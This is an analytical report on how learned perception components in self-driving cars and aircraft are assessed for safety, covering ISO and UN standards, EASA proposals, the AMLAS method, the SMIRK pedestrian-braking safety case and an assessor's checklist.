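This standard works well for the computer that runs a learned detector's network and for the code around the network. It works much less well for the network itself, because the standard's software methods depend on engineers being able to trace each requirement to particular lines of code. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites an assessment by Rick Salay and co-workers, who recommended adding tools and techniques made for the steps of machine learning.

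ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a detector missing a pedestrian under an umbrella. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard's process. Developers first test known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the car is to meet any that remain. If the risk is too high, they change the function, for example by lowering the maximum speed, and repeat the steps.

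ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, deals with AI components directly. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example for the British standards body BSI, sets out its requirements. Among other things, a team has to:

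- trace each safety requirement on the AI system to a requirement on the vehicle or to a known cause of error;
- analyse the training and test data for gaps that could lead to a dangerous error;
- give every test case a criterion for passing or failing;
- evaluate how the car's computer differs from the one the developers used;
- tell the engineers responsible for the rest of the vehicle where the AI system does not meet its requirements;
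- confirm that the requirements still hold once the AI system is in the vehicle.

UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the whole autonomous product, including its maintenance. It requires a safety case and lists many hazards and common mistakes that the case has to address. It also requires an independent assessment and measurements during operation that show whether the claims in the safety case are still true. If the case claims that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 at night, the company has to keep measuring something that would reveal a higher rate.

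None of the four documents sets a maximum miss rate for a detector. Each team chooses its own limit and justifies it, so two detectors of very different quality can both comply.

### UN rules on automated driving

Many of the binding rules come from the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. Countries that apply one of its regulations accept one another's type approvals under it. UN Regulation 157, from 2020, was the first on automated driving. It covers automated lane keeping on motorways, initially at up to 60 km/h and, after an amendment, up to 130 km/h. The approval authority runs tests and also examines the manufacturer's safety analysis and development processes. The careful-driver model that Yu and colleagues tried on cut-ins comes from this regulation.

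The forum's experts have since drafted rules for automated driving in general, and the forum planned to vote on them in June 2026. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests on tracks and roads, and safety reports after the vehicles enter service. One version is for countries with type approval and another is for countries that rely on self-certification. Both versions apply to the complete driving system, so neither offers a way to approve a perception module alone.

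### Aviation rules for learned components

Aviation authorities are still writing their rules for AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI applications by how much they involve people. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. EASA (2026) published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal covers the first two levels and, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, both supervised and unsupervised learning. The comment period closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments and would issue a second proposal for individual areas of aviation.

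EASA also publishes guidance as concept papers. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. A proposed third issue adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August. These papers are not law, but EASA already applies them to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that existing rules don't cover. One such project concerns perception. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, the head of EASA's AI programme said the agency might certify an AI-based traffic detection system early in 2026.

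The matching industry standard is late. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it, and they call it ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. The committee's slides gave June 2026 as the target for publication (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), and the public could comment on a draft until mid-September 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (June 2026) still lists the standard as under development, and EUROCAE plans the supporting information for June 2027. Until the rules and the standard are final, an applicant has to agree with the authority, project by project, on what evidence a learned component needs.

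### AMLAS stage by stage

The standards require a safety case but leave open how to build one for a neural network. AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method for this from the University of York. A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this detector meets its safety requirements on these roads", and divides it into smaller claims until a piece of evidence supports each one. AMLAS supplies a template for the argument at each of six stages. Paterson and colleagues illustrate them with a detector that finds stop signs:

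1. **Scope.** The team describes the vehicle, its surroundings and the detector's role, then allocates safety requirements to the detector. In the example, it must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
2. **Requirements for the network.** The team turns these into measures of performance and robustness. The example requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which must hold in rain, fog, glare and darkness and for signs that are damaged or half hidden.
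3. **Data.** The images must be relevant to the roads in question, accurately labelled, balanced between classes and complete across the listed conditions. The team keeps separate sets for development, for the developers' own tests and for final verification.
4. **Training.** The developers record each choice they make and the reason for it. Among the candidate networks that meet the requirements, they pick the one with the best balance between misses and false detections.
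5. **Verification.** People who did not develop the network test it on deliberately difficult data, such as half-hidden signs in fog. They add mathematical proofs where the network is small enough.
6. **Deployment.** The team repeats the tests on the car's own computer, where the network may have to run with less precise numbers. It also tests the network with the rest of the system and plans how to monitor it in service.

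The argument can easily fail between the first two stages. Suppose a detector finds the sign in 90% of frames, with no false detections, and misses it in the other 10%. Its average precision is 0.90, which meets the stage 2 requirement, but it misses the sign twice as often as stage 1 allows. The stage 1 limit also has a weakness, because a detector could meet it and still miss one sign in 20 for the entire time that sign is in view. Paterson and colleagues require the team to justify its threshold, and they acknowledge that defining precise measures for such requirements remains an open question.

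### SMIRK, a published safety case

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that a group of Swedish companies and researchers built for a driving simulator. Borg and colleagues published its code, data and complete safety case, which few if any carmakers have done for a learned component. The safety case follows AMLAS and contains 34 items of evidence.

When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The car brakes only if both checks succeed.

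The system must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A hazard analysis found two ways to violate this requirement. Missing a pedestrian could kill the pedestrian, although the driver can still brake. Braking for a pedestrian who isn't there could also kill someone, for example in a rear-end collision, and the driver has almost no chance to prevent it. Borg and colleagues set numerical limits for the component to address these hazards. They took one limit, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, from an example in the AMLAS guidance and adapted others from earlier research on pedestrian detection. They did not calculate the limits from a tolerable rate of harm.

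The operating limits are narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, without other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, upright and moving at constant speed in a straight line.

All the data came from the simulator, which offered eight human figures. The team trained the networks on three of them, used two for internal tests and kept three for verification: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. For objects that should not trigger braking, it used simple shapes such as cones and pyramids. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network carried out the verification, with these results:

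| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete component meets every requirement, but the measurement in the last row exceeds the written limit, which allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences. The paper compares this measurement with a 3% limit in its results tables and does not explain the change.

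The anomaly detector was meant to prevent ghost braking, and within 80 metres it cut false detections from 330 to 23. It also raised misses from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses were within 50 metres, where they are most dangerous, and 92% of them involved the construction worker, according to the published breakdown by pedestrian type. The training data contained no construction workers, so the anomaly detector treated the worker as an unfamiliar object. The trade-off was even worse than it looks from the totals, because many of the 330 false detections were real children with badly fitted boxes, and braking for them would have been correct.

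SMIRK's design could make these misses more serious, because once it has rejected an object as an anomaly, it keeps rejecting that object whatever later frames show. A single wrong rejection of a person could therefore stop the car from braking for them at all, and a per-frame miss rate does not measure this.

The team also ran the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a simple shape, then repeated them with small random changes. The car never braked for a shape. It braked in all 25 original pedestrian scenarios but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one collision, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h) and hit her at 15.99 m/s. By a hand calculation, braking at 8 m/s² from the start would have reduced the impact speed to about 12 km/h, so something must have delayed or weakened the braking. The published measurement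 starts from the radar's first warning, so it would not reveal a late warning.

Other gaps in SMIRK's safety case are easier to see. The detector missed 16% of pedestrians who were partly outside the camera's view, and the anomaly detector raised this to 22%. Every simulated pedestrian had the same radar signature. The simulated roads contained no bushes, signposts or animals that the network could mistake for a person, so the low rate of false detections is weak evidence of how SMIRK would perform on a real road. Borg and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They also report that the companies involved were so worried about liability that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what. That would be a serious defect in a commercial safety case, because an assessor needs to know who is responsible for each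 claim.

### The BSI example compared with SMIRK

Hawkins applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the same stop-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues use for AMLAS. AMLAS and the specification match closely in this example, but Hawkins is an author of both papers, so the match does not independently confirm that AMLAS satisfies the specification. The example still shows where the work for one fits into the other.

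| | SMIRK | BSI example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Brake for pedestrians | Find stop signs |
| Data | Simulated images of eight figures | About 52,000 images from German roads |
| Misses | A separate limit | Part of one limit on mean average precision |
| Published results | Misses and false detections by distance and type of pedestrian | A robustness curve for haze |
| Test of the whole system | 38 simulated scenarios, with variations | None |

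The BSI example uses real photographs, unlike SMIRK. The number of photographs and their 43 sign classes match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public dataset of close-up pictures of single signs. If the photographs come from that benchmark, they can be used to test whether a network classifies a sign correctly, but not whether it detects a sign in a street scene.

In the robustness test, the network met its requirement up to a haze level of 0.5, on a scale defined by the software that added the haze. To use this result, a team would have to find out what density of real fog corresponds to 0.5, and either show that the car will not encounter thicker fog or give it a way to detect when it does. Hawkins suggests restricting the car to driving in fog up to a certain level.

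The wording of requirements also needs checking. Paterson and colleagues limit false stop signs to fewer than 1% of frames. The BSI version requires that, where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". The intended meaning is presumably the same, but the literal wording allows a false stop sign in up to 99% of frames.

### Linking the component to the system

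Neither SMIRK nor the BSI example convincingly links the vehicle's safety to the detector's performance figures. Rick Salay, Krzysztof Czarnecki and colleagues address this gap in *The Missing Link* (2021). They point out that vehicle safety cases set requirements for the vehicle's behaviour and network safety cases set requirements for the network's performance, but usually no argument connects the two.

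A team using their template starts with a dangerous vehicle behaviour, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian, and identifies the patterns of perception error that could cause it. The team then limits how often each pattern may occur, so that the total risk stays acceptable. The main difference from an ordinary accuracy requirement is that each pattern is defined over time and in terms of the traffic situation.

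For SMIRK, one such pattern might be missing a pedestrian in every frame while she is between 30 and 15 metres away. At 15 m/s and ten frames per second, that is ten frames in a row. Because misses can persist from frame to frame, SMIRK's limit of 7% per frame does not control how often this happens. The team can instead set a limit on how often the pattern itself occurs, which a tester can check by counting encounters. The method still depends on the team thinking of all the dangerous patterns, including those that combine two kinds of error.

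### Whether a perception module can have its own certificate

Engineers disagree about whether an assessor can certify a perception module for reuse in different vehicles. Supporters argue that a supplier who sells one detector to five carmakers knows its training data and weaknesses better than they do, so having each carmaker repeat the whole assessment would be wasteful and probably less thorough. ISO 26262 already has a procedure for this, called a safety element out of context. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the vehicle and develops the part accordingly, and the carmaker checks the assumptions. The FAA similarly authorises the design of a satellite navigation receiver separately from its installation in an aircraft. A perception contract could play the same role for a detector.

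By contrast, Paterson and colleagues argue that a safety claim only makes sense for a particular system, role and environment. The same detector can be good enough for one planner but not another. Moving it to another car can also change its errors, as Zhu and colleagues found when the camera height and frame rate changed.

Supporters of reuse can answer that a certificate should state conditions such as camera height, frame rate and maximum speed. They can add that unknown conditions are as much of a problem for a whole vehicle, since nobody can list everything it will meet. However, driving the complete vehicle can reveal mismatches that nobody anticipated, which comparing a certificate with the vehicle's specification would miss because it covers only the conditions written down.

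The evidence supports a limited certificate. An assessor can reasonably confirm that, with a given sensor installation and software version, a module keeps its misses, false detections and delays within stated limits under stated conditions. This would save each carmaker a great deal of testing. The certificate should not state that the module is safe, because safety depends on things the assessor has not examined. In SMIRK's worst collision, for example, the car hit the pedestrian at almost full speed even though the detector recognised her in the first frame it received.

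### Components rated as not safety-relevant

A team that has rated a component QM under ISO 26262 may leave it out of further safety analysis. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that this is a mistake for AI components, because the rating concerns faults and a learned component can cause harm without having a fault.

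One example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception component decides whether the car is on a suitable road. Suppose the car is on a similar road beside the motorway and the component wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle. The team rated unintended activation S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM, reasoning that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is allowed. ISO 21448 still requires an evaluation of the remaining risk, because the situation could injure someone and is not easy to control.

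The general argument is sound, but the example may also show that the original rating was too low. If such roads are common enough for E3, or if driving with both hands off the wheel warrants C3, the table in ISO 26262 gives ASIL A. Abbaspour and colleagues also assume, without data, that the remaining risk is too high.

The paper derives requirements that the component classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. These requirements conflict if each confidence score counts as a classification. The component produces five scores a second, or 18,000 an hour, so 99% accuracy allows 180 errors an hour, which is 1,800 times the other limit. The paper also gives an example target of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per thousand kilometres, so a team would have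 to demonstrate that at most one in a thousand false classifications leads to an undesired event.

### A checklist for an assessor

EASA suggests that authorities begin by asking what the system is for, what nobody should use it for, and whether the role it gives to people is realistic. They should also establish which evidence they can examine themselves. For a perception module, an assessor can then ask for the following:

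| Evidence to ask for | Signs of a weak case |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions, and how the vehicle recognises that it has left them | Conditions too vague to test, or a limit on fog in a car that cannot measure fog |
| A calculation from tolerable harm to each permitted error rate | Limits copied from another project, or a single average precision score |
| The origin of the data, with counts by type of person, weather and light | No data on groups the car will certainly meet, such as road workers |
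| Misses for each encounter, and the longest run of missed frames | Only rates per frame |
| Results with each protective mechanism switched on and off | Fewer false alarms, with no figure for additional misses |
| Joint failures of sensors that are supposed to back each other up | Multiplied failure rates without evidence of independence |
| Tests of the exact software on the vehicle's own computer | Results from an earlier version or another camera position |
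| An explanation of every collision in the system tests | A verdict of "passed" beside an unexplained collision |
| A list of components rated QM, with the analysis under ISO 21448 | Exclusion from analysis because of the rating |
| The names of those who set, ran and judged the tests | Developers who chose the verification data |
| A measurement in service for each main claim, and a person who must act on it | A plan to wait for accident reports |

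An assessor with little time can learn a lot by following one requirement from beginning to end, checking where its limit came from, which data tested it, whether the results use the same limit, and what happened in the cases that failed. Anyone can do this for SMIRK from the published documents, and would find the limit that changed from 1% to 3% within an hour or so. For a commercial module, the assessor should secure access to the raw results before agreeing to the work.
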